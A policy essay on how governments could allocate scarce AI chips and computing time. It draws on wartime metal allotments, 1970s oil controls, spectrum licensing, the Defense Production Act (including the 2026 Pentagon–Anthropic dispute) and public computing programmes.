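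Whether public allocation does better than sale depends largely on what alternatives a rejected applicant has. A company turned away by one cloud provider can try another, but one turned away by a national agency that controls all computing time has to leave the country. A small public programme alongside a private market threatens nobody's independence and gives researchers another option. For the most advanced chips, there is hardly any private alternative to TSMC, so the case for public oversight is stronger, though few governments have any authority over the company.

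The risk that an allocator will punish its enemies also depends on how much discretion it has. A government that auctions computing time or draws lots among eligible applicants has few opportunities to do this, unlike a private seller that ranks its customers by its own judgement. The objection to state power therefore applies most strongly to case-by-case decisions with vague criteria, such as the "public interest" standard in radio licensing.

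Users could also manage computing power themselves. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) builds on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who showed that communities had managed fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations without private owners or state control. The successful communities tended to have clear membership, rules that users could change, monitors who answered to the users and penalties that started small. Several universities could own a computing cluster on these terms. The members would know each other's work better than a ministry would, and none could use the cluster to dominate the rest.

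Sharing computing power through a commons would be much harder for the largest clusters, which cost billions of dollars. The members have to buy the hardware before they can share it, and each has a reason to use more than it pays for. Garrido-Merchán lists the shortage of computing power and free-riding among the main obstacles. A commons also cannot change how TSMC or Nvidia divides its output among customers.

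### Different rules for different layers

Litowitz and colleagues conclude that no single allocation method suits the whole supply chain, and recommend different rules for chips, tokens and the questions people ask.

For chips, they recommend regulation like that used for electricity networks, because they see chipmaking as a natural monopoly, an industry in which one firm can supply the market more cheaply than several. The high concentration of leading-edge chipmaking is consistent with this, though TSMC may also owe its position to being better than its rivals. But regulators would have less time to study costs than they do with power lines, which last for decades, because chip designs change every year or two. Regulated prices could also discourage new factories, as the price ceiling did in the earlier example.

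One proposal for tokens would rely on competition law and on rules that make companies disclose what their models can do, on the assumption that several companies will compete to sell tokens. But these companies depend on a far more concentrated supply of chips, so competition between them will not prevent a shortage.

The economist Kenneth Arrow observed that a buyer cannot know what information is worth before receiving it. One argument is that this problem, together with the gap between private and social value, will probably make some public allocation necessary for fields such as basic science and public health.

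The number of questions that data centres can answer is unlikely to be the constraint. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that US data centres could answer up to 2,200 short questions a day for every person on Earth by 2028, or about 225 if each exchange were ten times as long. These figures assume the highest forecast of AI electricity use, no improvement in efficiency since 2024 and no electricity spent on training. AI agents that work on a task for hours use far more tokens, so a research group could still run short for lack of money or chips. A government can address a lack of money by paying for researchers' tokens, without having to decide which questions they ask.

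## What happened when governments allocated other scarce inputs?

The United States has allocated metals, oil and radio frequencies on a large scale, and economists have had decades to study how often officials chose badly and how long they took to decide.

### Metals in the Second World War

When the United States rearmed in 1940 and 1941, officials gave each military contract a priority rating. Manufacturers had to fill higher-rated orders first, so A-1 came before A-2. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996) explain in *The Paradox of Planning* that so many orders were rated A-1 that the ratings no longer showed which were most urgent. An official who rated every contract A-1 could not be blamed for a late delivery. Contractors could also rate their own orders to subcontractors, and they chose A-1 too. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, and it later added even higher ratings.

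A rating determines which order a mill fills first, but it doesn't limit the total ordered. If a mill can make 100 tons of steel a month and officials have issued A-1 ratings for 150 tons, the ratings don't determine which 50 tons of orders go unfilled. That depends on who ordered first or complained loudest. If the Navy then gets a new AA rating for its ships, the Army will ask for one for its tanks, and soon there are AA orders for 150 tons.

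President Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942. The board first tried to allocate scarce materials by reviewing each manufacturer's contracts and inventories and deciding how much the manufacturer could buy. The scheme covered many materials, and the board had too few staff to run it. Time magazine reported that year that red tape had made the scheme unworkable.

The board announced a replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, in November 1942. It rationed only steel, copper and aluminium, and it worked in four steps:

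1. Each "claimant agency", such as the War Department or the Navy, estimated how much metal its programmes needed.
2. The board compared the total with the expected supply and allotted each agency a fixed quantity.
3. The agency cut its programmes to fit and divided the metal among its main contractors.
4. The contractors passed on allotment numbers, which worked like ration tickets, to their subcontractors and finally to the mills.

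In the example of the 100-ton mill, the board might allot 60 tons to the Navy and 40 to the Army. The Navy could still put destroyers ahead of barges, but it could no longer get more steel by calling everything urgent. The board also had far fewer decisions to make, because it dealt mainly with the agencies and left decisions about individual projects to people who knew them. There were seven agencies at first and fourteen by August 1943 (U.S. Naval Institute, 1943).

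Landon-Lane and Rockoff reproduce the board's figures for the last quarter of 1943:

| Metal | Expected supply | Agencies requested | Board allotted | Agencies passed on to contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 15.4 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 345 | 450 | 364 | 331 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 782 | 803 | 728 | 686 |

The agencies asked for 27 percent more carbon steel than the mills could make, partly because they expected the board to cut whatever they asked for. More surprisingly, the last two columns show that agencies did not use all the tickets they had fought for. They passed tickets on for only 88 percent of the aluminium supply. Landon-Lane and Rockoff infer that the tickets were not worth much by then, because the metal was no longer very scarce.

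Historians nevertheless rate the plan highly. The journalist Eliot Janeway, whose 1951 book did most to establish its reputation, pointed out that munitions output rose from about $30 billion in 1942 to nearly $60 billion in 1943. But the plan became compulsory only in July 1943, and Landon-Lane and Rockoff found from monthly figures that munitions production had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak by then. Copper output peaked in June 1943 and aluminium output in October, because orders were falling. In their regression controlling for unemployment, the plan's estimated effect was positive for most kinds of munitions but never statistically distinguishable from zero.

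The timing is strong evidence against Janeway's claim. It is weaker evidence against allotments as a method, since the plan arrived when the shortage was already easing and might have done more in early 1942. But the delay does count against the method. Compulsory operation began eight months after the announcement, and the papers of Eberstadt, the banker who designed the plan, suggest that the main difficulty was finding people who understood metals and would move to Washington. Not everyone complied. The office that allocated aluminium shapes to aircraft makers overstated its needs and, for two quarters, did not make the cuts needed to stay within its allotment.

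Landon-Lane and Rockoff think that financial incentives did more than planning to increase munitions production. They compare the mobilisation to a gold rush, in which the government offered prices that made munitions very profitable and companies hurried to supply them. Critics had accused Alcoa, the dominant aluminium maker, of expanding too slowly. Once federal contracts offered it substantial profits at little risk, it built new plants, and its production tripled between 1941 and 1943. Such contracts resemble Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers more than rationing.

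The government revived the plan in July 1951 for the Korean War, under the Defense Production Act. Time reported that defence producers got their metal first this time, and civilian manufacturers had to scramble for what was left.

### Oil in the 1970s

President Nixon froze prices throughout the economy in August 1971, and controls on crude oil outlasted the freeze by most of a decade. In November 1973, during the Arab oil embargo, Congress passed a law under which officials allocated oil and fuel among refiners and dealers.

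From 1975 the rules set a low price for output from an existing field up to its 1975 level, and a higher price for extra output and oil from new fields. Policymakers wanted to take the windfall on wells that companies had drilled before prices rose without discouraging new drilling. Capping the rent of existing chips and exempting new ones would follow the same logic.

But the higher price was still far below the world price. In 1979 old oil sold for $5.95 a barrel on average and new oil for $13.20, while uncontrolled oil sold for about $22.93. Yvonne Levy, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, estimated in 1981 how much this gap reduced output. She took supply elasticities from other studies (0.2 for existing fields and 0.3 to 0.8 for new ones) and multiplied them by the price gap. For new oil, a rise from $13.20 to $22.93 is a 74 percent increase, so an elasticity of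 0.3 implies about 22 percent more output.

Her lowest estimates imply that American producers would have pumped 10 percent more oil at the uncontrolled prices of 1976 and 29 percent more at those of 1979. These are long-run responses, so the 29 percent is what producers would eventually have added if the 1979 price gap had lasted, not the output lost that year. Levy thought her highest estimate for 1979, 73 percent, was unrealistic because the best fields were running down. That depletion also explains much of the fall in output, which began before the controls had much effect. American production fell 10 percent between 1970 and 1979 and would have fallen 24 percent without new oil from Alaska.

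The controls also gave some producers reasons to pump less oil. From September 1976, fields producing ten barrels a day or less per well received the world price, so the owner of a slightly more productive, high-cost field could gain by cutting output. Once people expected the controls to end, owners could also profit by leaving oil in the ground. Chip owners have little reason to wait, because chips lose value while idle, but a foundry could postpone a new factory until a price cap expired.

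Refiners that could buy cheap domestic oil had an advantage over refiners that relied on imports. The government evened this out through the entitlements programme, which began in 1974. A refiner needed an entitlement for each barrel of cheap oil it processed, and received entitlements in proportion to the total amount of oil it processed. Refiners with more than the average share of cheap oil had to buy entitlements from the others.

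Entitlements were meant to share cheap domestic oil fairly, but they also subsidized foreign oil at a time when the government wanted to depend on it less. Suppose 30 percent of the country's crude is cheap oil that costs $8 less than imported oil. Each barrel a refiner processes, including an imported one, then earns it 0.3 of an entitlement, worth 0.3 × $8 = $2.40. If imported oil costs $14, the refiner pays $11.60 after selling the entitlement, so it will import oil even when its customers value it at less than the $14 the country pays. The actual subsidy averaged $2.35 a barrel over 1975–78, according to Regulation's *Why Oil Prices Should Be Decontrolled* (1979).

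Kalt and Navarro cite estimates that, by mid-1979, the price controls were adding about 2 million barrels a day to American imports and the entitlements programme about another 1 million. Levy's lowest estimate for 1979 is roughly consistent with these figures, working out at 2.5 million barrels a day of lost domestic output.

These numbers allow a rough calculation of the waste:

- The controls replaced 730 million barrels of domestic oil a year with imports. If the saving from producing that oil at home ranged evenly from nothing up to the $9.73 gap between the new-oil price and the uncontrolled price, the average was about $4.87 a barrel, or $3.6 billion a year.
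- The entitlements programme added 365 million barrels of imports a year. If their value to customers fell short of their cost by between nothing and $2.44, the subsidy in May 1979, the average loss was $1.22 a barrel, or about $0.4 billion a year.

The total of about $4 billion is probably too low for the first item, because the gap on old oil was larger. It also leaves out the time drivers spent queueing for gasoline in 1973–74 and 1979. Suppose a driver waits 20 minutes to buy 10 gallons at 20 cents below the market-clearing price. The driver saves $2, but if the driver's time is worth $6 an hour, the wait also costs $2. The seller loses $2 of revenue and the driver gains nothing. People whose time is worth less still gain, so queues redistribute some of the benefit of the low price, but much of it is lost to waiting.

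Drivers do appear to weigh time against money in this way. In 1980 price ceilings forced some California service stations to charge less than their competitors, and the economists Robert Deacon and Jon Sonstelie used drivers' choices between the two to estimate the value of their time. A queue for chips takes less of buyers' time, since they don't have to wait in person, but a start-up may lose its market before its order is filled.

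The allocation rules made some queues worse because they based each dealer's share of fuel on its past sales. When people cut back on long trips, cities could run short while places that depended on holiday traffic had fuel to spare. The cost of such misallocation is clearer for natural gas, which was under price ceilings from 1954 to 1989. Lucas Davis and Lutz Kilian estimate that it averaged $4.6 billion a year in the residential market alone, which roughly triples earlier estimates of the total loss to consumers.

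President Reagan lifted the last controls on crude oil in January 1981. By then Congress had introduced a "windfall profit tax", which took 70 percent of large companies' gains on most old oil but only 30 percent of gains on newly discovered oil. Under Levy's most cautious assumptions, output in 1985 would be 19 percent higher with decontrol and the tax than with continued controls, and 32 percent higher with decontrol alone. These forecasts assumed steadily rising oil prices, but prices fell during the 1980s. The ranking of the three policies still holds as long as the market price stays above the controlled price.

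### Radio licences

Radio spectrum, the frequencies that carry wireless signals, is the most like land of the three because nobody can make more of it. From 1927 until the early 1980s, the United States awarded contested licences free of charge after hearings. GAO's *Strong Support for Extending FCC's Auction Authority Exists* (2005), a report by the US government's audit office, found that the hearings took more than 18 months on average. In the 30 largest mobile phone markets, they took 752 days.

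The FCC had more than 1,400 mobile licences to award and did not want to hold hearings for all of them. Congress let it use lotteries instead, and it awarded mobile licences this way from 1984 to 1989. Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, reports almost 400,000 applications, or about 280 for each licence. Applicants had to show that they had the money and skill to build a telephone network, and firms known as application mills sold them the paperwork to prove it. Hazlett estimates that applying cost $500 million to $1 billion in total, or roughly $1,250 to $2,500 an application, and thinks the Treasury lost several times as much by not selling the licences.

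Many winners had no intention of running a network and sold their licences to companies that did. Resale therefore corrected the allocation, but GAO found that this could take several years. The lottery also shows that entry requirements do little to screen applicants when a prize is worth millions and a consultant can supply whatever the form asks for.

Congress authorised spectrum auctions in 1993, and the first began on 25 July 1994. It raised $617 million from ten national paging and messaging licences after 47 rounds of bidding over five days. The average wait for a licence fell to less than a year. By August 2023 the FCC had held 100 auctions and raised more than $233 billion (FCC, 2023).

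Auctions find the highest bidder quickly, but someone still has to check that the bidder can pay. Winning bids passed $20 billion by April 1996, but GAO counted only about $14.5 billion for the Treasury by late 2005. Much of the gap probably comes from a 1996 auction in which the FCC let small businesses pay in instalments. Some of the winners bid more than they could afford and declared bankruptcy. In a 2014 auction, two bidders won more than 700 licences and then defaulted on 197 of them, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FCC's authority to hold auctions lapsed in March 2023 and Congress did not restore it until July 2025, so the licences went unused for over a decade. In June 2026 the FCC resold them and a few others for more than $3.5 billion (Winslow, 2026, *FCC Raises $3.5 Billion in AWS-3 Wireless Auction*).

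GAO found that companies passed little or none of the cost of their bids on to customers, although critics had warned that they would. A company that has paid for a licence cannot get the money back, so it charges whatever price maximises its profit from then on, just as it would with a free licence. As with the tax on computing capacity discussed earlier, the same reasoning applies to chips that already exist but not to chips that nobody has built yet.

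Economists proposed charging for licences decades before Congress approved auctions in 1993, and the first proposals for a fee date from 1927. Ronald Coase attributed the resistance to a failure to think seriously about prices. Hazlett doubts that politicians were making a mistake. The US Constitution barred the government from controlling programmes directly, but a broadcaster with a free licence that the government might not renew had good reason to stay on friendly terms with it. Congress exempted radio and television from the auctions, which fits Hazlett's explanation. Defenders of hearings replied that free licences obliged stations to serve the public, but studies found that the stations mostly kept the profits and did not deliver such programmes. One estimate attributed about 80 percent of the profits of the main television stations to the scarcity of licences.

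Some of that scarcity came from the FCC's limits on how companies could use each licence. The Cato Institute pointed out that a television station with spare frequencies could not use them for mobile phones. In a four-day test in New York City in 2004, engineers found signals on only 13 percent of the spectrum between 30 megahertz and 2.9 gigahertz. Not all of the remaining 87 percent was available, since some users, such as emergency services, need quiet channels in reserve, but the result suggests that the country could have used its fixed supply much more fully.

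Releasing more spectrum may matter more than choosing the right companies to receive it. Hazlett and Muñoz (2009), in *A welfare analysis of spectrum allocation policies*, compared 28 mobile telephone markets and criticised economists for judging policy by auction revenue, because a rule that creates a monopoly also raises the price of a licence. Consumers in the United States gained at least ten times as much each year from mobile licences as the companies earned in profit, by estimates from around 2000. If a government held back spectrum to raise its price, the public would lose far more than the government collected. The same could happen if a regulator limited the number of data centres and auctioned the permits.

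### How far do these goods resemble chips?

| | Wartime metals | Oil | Radio spectrum | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could supply grow? | Yes, within two years or so | Yes, slowly | No, but rules limited how much people could use | Hardly at all within months, a great deal over several years |
| Were units interchangeable? | Mostly, within one grade and shape | Mostly | No | Partly |
| Was there one agreed goal? | Yes, to win the war | No | No | No |
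| How long did the scheme last? | About two years | Nearly ten years | Since 1927 | – |

Chip supply is roughly fixed over a few months, like spectrum, but over several years it can respond to prices, like oil. A price cap would probably harm chip supply more than it harmed oil supply. American refiners could replace lost domestic oil with imports at the world price, but if TSMC and the memory makers postponed a factory, nobody could import the missing chips. Wartime metal output could grow quickly because the American economy still had idle workers and plants after the Depression, whereas leading-edge foundries had no such slack in 2026.

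Allotments work best when one unit can replace another. The War Production Board could allot carbon steel by the ton and leave the details to contractors, though it still had to list the exact forms and shapes that each ticket covered. An allotment of 1,000 H100-equivalents is much vaguer. A laboratory with software written for Nvidia chips may get little from TPUs of the same rated speed, and a thousand chips scattered over ten sites cannot train a large model together. Wafers, memory and packaging capacity are easier to count. They also resemble the three metals in that almost every advanced accelerator needs all of them, so a plan modelled on the wartime one would make more sense for these inputs than for finished chips. The United States could not run such a plan alone, because most of that capacity is in Taiwan and South Korea.

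The wartime agencies fought over steel, but they shared the aim of winning the war, so the board could judge each request by whether it served that aim. Oil policy had to protect consumers, treat refiners equally, encourage drilling and reduce imports at the same time, and the entitlements programme helped to equalise the treatment of refiners but made it harder to reduce imports. Public allocation of chips would probably be more like oil policy, since officials would have to weigh defence, scientific research, economic growth and safety against each other. A narrower scheme, such as one that supplied only the armed forces or only university scientists, would be closer to the wartime case.

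Delay would also do more damage with chips than it did with any of these goods. A frequency is as good as new after sitting idle for ten years, so the lottery winners' delays wasted time but did not damage the spectrum, and oil left in the ground is still there. A leading chip design is typically used to train the largest models for 3.9 years. The average FCC hearing would have used up more than a third of that time, and a hearing for one of the largest mobile markets would have used up more than half.

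## Can a government put its own orders first?

The United States revived its metals allotments for the Korean War under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which still lets the President put government orders ahead of everyone else's. The act originally had seven parts, called titles. Congress dropped four of them in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The remaining three are Title I, on priorities and allocation; Title III, which lets the government finance or buy production; and Title VII, which contains the definitions and some smaller powers.

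### How a rated order works

A priority order under Title I is an ordinary purchase contract with a rating on it. Commerce Department regulations set the procedure:

1. An agency places an order that carries a rating and a delivery date. There are only two ratings, DO and the higher DX, and the Secretary of Defense or the deputy must approve each programme that uses DX. That makes it harder for everyone to claim the top grade, as contractors did in 1941.
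2. A supplier that normally sells the item must accept the order, and may not charge more than it charges other customers.
3. If it cannot otherwise meet the delivery date, it postpones unrated orders.
4. It puts the same rating on the parts it has to buy, so its own suppliers must put the order first too.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that a supplier may normally refuse a priority order if the buyer rejects the supplier's regular terms of sale or if the supplier does not supply the item. The Commerce Department can override both grounds. Refusing without a valid ground can bring criminal penalties. The Defense Production Act also protects a company that complies from damages claims by customers whose orders it delays as a result.

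Suppose a chip designer ships 100 accelerators a month and already has orders for 1,000. A new government order for 200 would normally arrive in months 11 and 12. With a priority rating it arrives in the first two months, which saves the government 200 × 10 = 2,000 chip-months of waiting. Everyone else waits two months longer, which adds 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 chip-months. As long as output is fixed, the gain and the loss are equal whatever the size of the order. Moving the order ahead therefore does good only if a month's delay hurts the government more than it hurts the other buyers. The price doesn't show whether it does, since the government pays what everyone pays.

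The supplier also decides which of its other customers will wait. Nvidia could spread the delay evenly or put most of it on its smallest buyers, who are the least able to complain.

Under American law, a rated order could bind Nvidia, as well as TSMC's factories in Arizona, but not the factories in Taiwan and South Korea that make most of Nvidia's wafers and memory.

### The power to allocate

Title I also lets the President require companies to accept contracts, and lets the President allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defence. An allocation can set how much each buyer gets, as the wartime metals allotments did, as well as who goes first. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's appeals court, who found that presidents had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

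Before using Title I to control how a material is distributed across the civilian market, the President must find both that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot be met without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The second finding concerns the side effects of defence buying. If the armed forces need so much copper that civilian factories would go short, for example, the government may manage how civilians share the rest.

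The statute requires the findings only for control of general civilian distribution, which is why the Defense Department can routinely rate contracts without them. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), however, describes them as conditions on Title I as a whole.

### From copper to infant formula

Presidents have used the Act for much more than weapons, and often without priority orders.

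| Period | Power | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Korean War | Allocation | Dividing copper, aluminium and other materials between military and civilian producers |
| 2020–21 | Priorities and Title III money | Vaccines, test kits and medical supplies |
| 2022 | Priorities | Ingredients and parts for infant formula |
| 2023 | Title VII information-gathering | Reports from AI developers on training runs and safety tests, under an order since rescinded |
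| June 2026 | Title VII voluntary agreements | Munitions |
| October 2026 | Title III money | Petrol and diesel refining |

During the pandemic, federal agencies put priority ratings on vaccine contracts, and the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021 provided $10 billion for use under the Defense Production Act. Because the government used ratings and money at the same time, it is hard to say how many extra doses came from the ratings alone. The harm to other buyers is easier to see. In December 2020, Horizon Therapeutics ran short of Tepezza, its drug for thyroid eye disease, because the contract manufacturer Catalent had to make vaccines first. The closest the government has come to a modern allocation was in April 2020, when the federal emergency agency FEMA held back exports of masks and medical gloves so it could decide whether Americans needed them.

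The infant formula case better supports the argument that priorities can add supply. Abbott closed a large factory in Michigan in February 2022 over possible contamination, and store shelves emptied. In May, President Biden invoked Title I, and the government gave formula makers priority for ingredients such as sugar and corn syrup, and for filters that a rival producer, Reckitt, needed to run at full capacity. Formula uses little of the country's sugar, so this hardly affected other buyers. When an expensive factory is held up by a cheap missing part, giving it priority for that part can raise total output.

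Data centres sometimes wait on parts such as large transformers, and a rated order for one could bring a building full of idle accelerators into use. The hospital or utility that had ordered the transformer would wait instead, so the gain depends on how that buyer would have used it. Rating the accelerators, which are the scarce and expensive part, would add no computing power.

The two latest uses in the table involved no priority orders. For weapons, the administration used a section of the Act that lets companies and the government plan production together (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*). For fuel, it chose to spend the Act's money on refining, which the experts in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) doubted would help.

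### Buying GPUs for a public cloud

Joel Dodge's *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (2024), a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposed using the Act to build a government-owned computing service. Supporters of a public cloud hope it would add competition to a concentrated industry and serve public research. Dodge argued that the President could start one without waiting for Congress to fund it.

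Under the plan, the President would first declare under Title III that GPUs are essential to national defence, that the market would not supply enough without action, and that buying them this way is the most practical and cost-effective method. The government could then buy chips "for Government use or resale". Purchases above $50 million normally need an act of Congress, but the President can waive both this limit and the required declarations in a national emergency, or by determining that a shortfall would severely impair national defence. Dodge notes that presidents often use these waivers. The government would use Title I to move its order to the front of Nvidia's queue, and pay from the Defense Production Act Fund.

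Much depends on the definition of national defence. Congress widened it in 2003 to cover the protection of critical infrastructure, including computer systems, and Dodge argues that cloud computing falls well within it. That reading is fair, but Title III purchases must also build up or protect the domestic industrial base. Buying accelerators made largely in Taiwan does so only if the cloud itself counts as part of that base.

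Dodge would also require the President to find that defence needs cannot be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. That looks difficult, because federal spending on AI, nearly all of it military, came to $4.6 billion in 2023, while Nvidia alone now takes in more than $100 billion a quarter. But if the findings apply only to control of general distribution, a simple rated order for cloud computing would not need them.

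Colin Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (Cato Institute, 2026) criticises presidents of both parties for subsidising favoured industries under "an ever-expanding definition of national defense". A research cloud justified as defence infrastructure would be another example, whatever its merits.

Money limits the plan more than law does. The Fund may carry over no more than $750 million, not counting the current year's appropriation, and Congress gave it $588 million in fiscal year 2024. At an illustrative $30,000 a chip, $750 million buys 25,000 H100s, with nothing left for servers, buildings or electricity. Those chips would provide about 1.4 percent of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Dodge suggests bargaining for a discount, with the government's legal right to use patented inventions without permission as leverage. But Nvidia would know that the government could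 not easily get the chips made elsewhere. The Fund also depends on Congress for money each year, while a data centre needs power and staff for as long as it runs.

The Pentagon has since requested far more for the Act, about $30.4 billion in its fiscal year 2027 budget. The Congressional Research Service lists $6.8 billion for chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions among the main uses. A President who wanted a large public cloud could ask for the money the same way, but then Congress would be paying for it, which Dodge hoped to avoid.

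The economic objection is that a priority order takes chips from other buyers without adding any. Dodge agrees that this is true in the near term, and cites an expert in a 2022 GAO report on semiconductors who warned that defence orders could leave a maker of lifesaving medical equipment short of chips. Dodge expected the pressure to ease as new American chip factories opened, but two years later the leading foundries were still full.

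Still, the objection is weak at this scale, because 25,000 H100s equal little more than one percent of the computing power that Broadcom alone shipped in the third quarter of 2026. Other buyers would barely notice, as long as Nvidia did not make a handful of start-ups bear the whole delay. A government would need a much better reason to put its orders first if it were building a public cloud big enough to compete with Amazon's.

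### The threat to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to change the terms of an AI contract. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until that Friday to accept its terms. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those limits, but in January Hegseth had ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days.

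According to Rozenshtein, whether the Act permits this depends on what the government demands. If it wanted only to use the ordinary service ahead of other customers, it would have a strong case, because agencies already buy software and IT services with priority ratings. Other users would immediately lose capacity, since a data centre running at its limit would have to turn some of them away.

If the Pentagon demanded Claude without the contractual limits, the result would be much less certain. The government could argue that the model is the same and only the terms differ, and that the allocation power lets the President set conditions. Anthropic could argue that the limits are part of what it sells, so the Pentagon would be demanding a product it doesn't offer to anyone. The regulation on regular terms of sale gives Anthropic some support, though the Commerce Department could set it aside.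 Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

A demand to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be the hardest to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Some agencies, including FEMA, believe the Defense Production Act can compel companies to make things they do not normally make. Baker replies that Congress would have said so clearly. Courts have also grown sceptical of agencies that find sweeping powers in vague statutes. The government does have one textual argument, which is that the Act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology. Rozenshtein compares the case with the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which a judge in New York refused to order. The government would have a stronger legal basis here than it had against Apple, because the Defense Production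 Act does grant a power to compel. Retraining would also raise the unsettled question of whether a company's choices in training a model are protected speech.

Anthropic would probably have had to comply under protest and ask a court for an emergency order within days. Rozenshtein thinks the uncertainty may have helped Hegseth, because a threat can change a company's behaviour without reaching a judge. He also points out that Hegseth contradicted himself by calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk while treating its technology as too important to do without. The Pentagon later designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026.

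Officials can also protect their own supply without issuing an order. Press reports in mid-2026 claimed that the White House opposed wider access to Mythos, a more powerful Anthropic model, partly because more customers would leave less capacity for the government. The motive is hard to check because worries about misuse would lead to the same objection. If the reports are right, the government got something close to priority without a rating or a published finding, and displaced customers had nothing to challenge in court.

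### Is the Act still in force?

Most of the Act will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. In December 2025, a defence law moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). President Trump then signed a stopgap funding law on 2 September (National Law Review, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). That law moved the date to 11 December and changed nothing else in the Act (Congressional Record, 2026), so the government still has the same powers on the same terms.

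Congress has considered tighter limits. The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026, would renew the law until September 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. It would cap control of civilian distribution at one year, which the President could extend by up to 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would also raise the Fund's carry-over limit to $2 billion and allow large Title III purchases without an act of Congress.

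Under that bill, a President could get priority for GPUs only after declaring a national emergency that the order addressed. This might restrain a secretary making threats in a contract dispute, but it would do less to stop a determined President, since dozens of declared emergencies are already in force. The easier rules for Title III would also make Dodge's cloud simpler to fund.

In July the House added a renewal of the Act through 2031 to its annual defence bill, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. The Senate's version had not reached the floor by late October, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). In early December negotiators were discussing another stopgap funding bill, lasting into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). That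 bill could also extend the Act, as the last one did.

A short lapse would do limited damage. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, and from October 1990 to August 1991, through the Gulf War. The law firm Haynes Boone writes in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* that agencies cannot sign new rated contracts during a lapse but can arguably keep placing rated orders under contracts they signed earlier. A new programme, such as a public cloud, could not sign rated contracts until Congress renewed the Act.

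### Priority in Europe and China

The European Union has a narrower power of the same kind. Under its Chips Act, which took effect in September 2023, the European Commission can issue priority orders only after the member states' governments have declared a semiconductor crisis on its proposal. The orders must serve critical sectors such as health, energy and defence. They can bind factories with a special status under the Act and other chip companies that accepted this possibility when they took public money. The Commission must set a fair price, and a company that cannot fill an order may ask for a review.

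Companies in Europe therefore know about the obligation before they build, and they get something in return. That reduces the risk that a government will change the terms after a factory is built, although some firms may turn down the status to avoid the orders. The power would do little to ease a shortage of AI chips, because no European factory makes Nvidia's accelerators.

China's approach seems to be much less formal. Press reports from November 2025 onwards describe officials steering the foundry SMIC's output towards Huawei, which is consistent with Nikkei Asia's account of government influence over allocation. Here the state is putting a favoured company first. Favouritism may not be the only reason, since Huawei has its own accelerators, servers and networking equipment, and concentrating scarce wafers on one good design can yield more computing power than spreading them over several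 weaker ones.

This hurts other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon, and the cloud companies that wanted an alternative to Huawei. Nobody has published figures for how many wafers the designers lost, but even a small shift can hurt them badly. If a foundry makes 20,000 advanced wafers a month and one customer's share rises from 50 to 70 percent, the others' supply falls from 10,000 wafers to 6,000, a loss of 40 percent. If Nvidia put a rated order ahead of an American start-up's, the start-up could still look for rented GPUs or Google's TPUs, but US rules keep Cambricon from having its advanced AI chips made at TSMC.

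## How well do public computing programmes share out what they have?

A government that obtains chips, by priority order or ordinary purchase, still has to decide who uses them. One of the best-documented attempts is Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR), which gives universities and companies time on two supercomputers. The government published an evaluation of the programme's first phase in November 2026.

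### How a programme works

*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, sorts public computing programmes into four types. A government can build general scientific supercomputers, as the US Department of Energy does, or machines designed for AI, as Britain has. It can also fund a network of smaller centres, some of them private, or give users vouchers to spend with commercial providers.

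On a publicly owned machine, a successful applicant usually receives a budget of GPU-hours. Scheduling software starts each job when enough GPUs are free, and often gives lower priority to groups that have recently used a lot of computing time. If one project doesn't use its budget, others can run more jobs, but GPU time is lost when no jobs are waiting. Operators therefore have a reason to award more hours than the machine can supply. If projects typically use 70 percent of their budgets, an operator can award about 143 hours for every 100 it has, though everyone will wait longer if all the projects submit jobs at once.

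Agencies choose among applicants in several ways, including peer review and first come, first served. Peer review, in which experts compare proposals, takes time but makes sense for large awards, where a bad choice wastes a lot of computing time. First come, first served is quick and leaves officials little discretion, but it favours applicants who hear about the scheme early and have staff free to apply. The European Union's AI factories, a group of public supercomputing centres, use both. Under their 2025 rules, start-ups asking for small amounts of time get it in order of application, while experts review requests above 50,000 GPU-hours.

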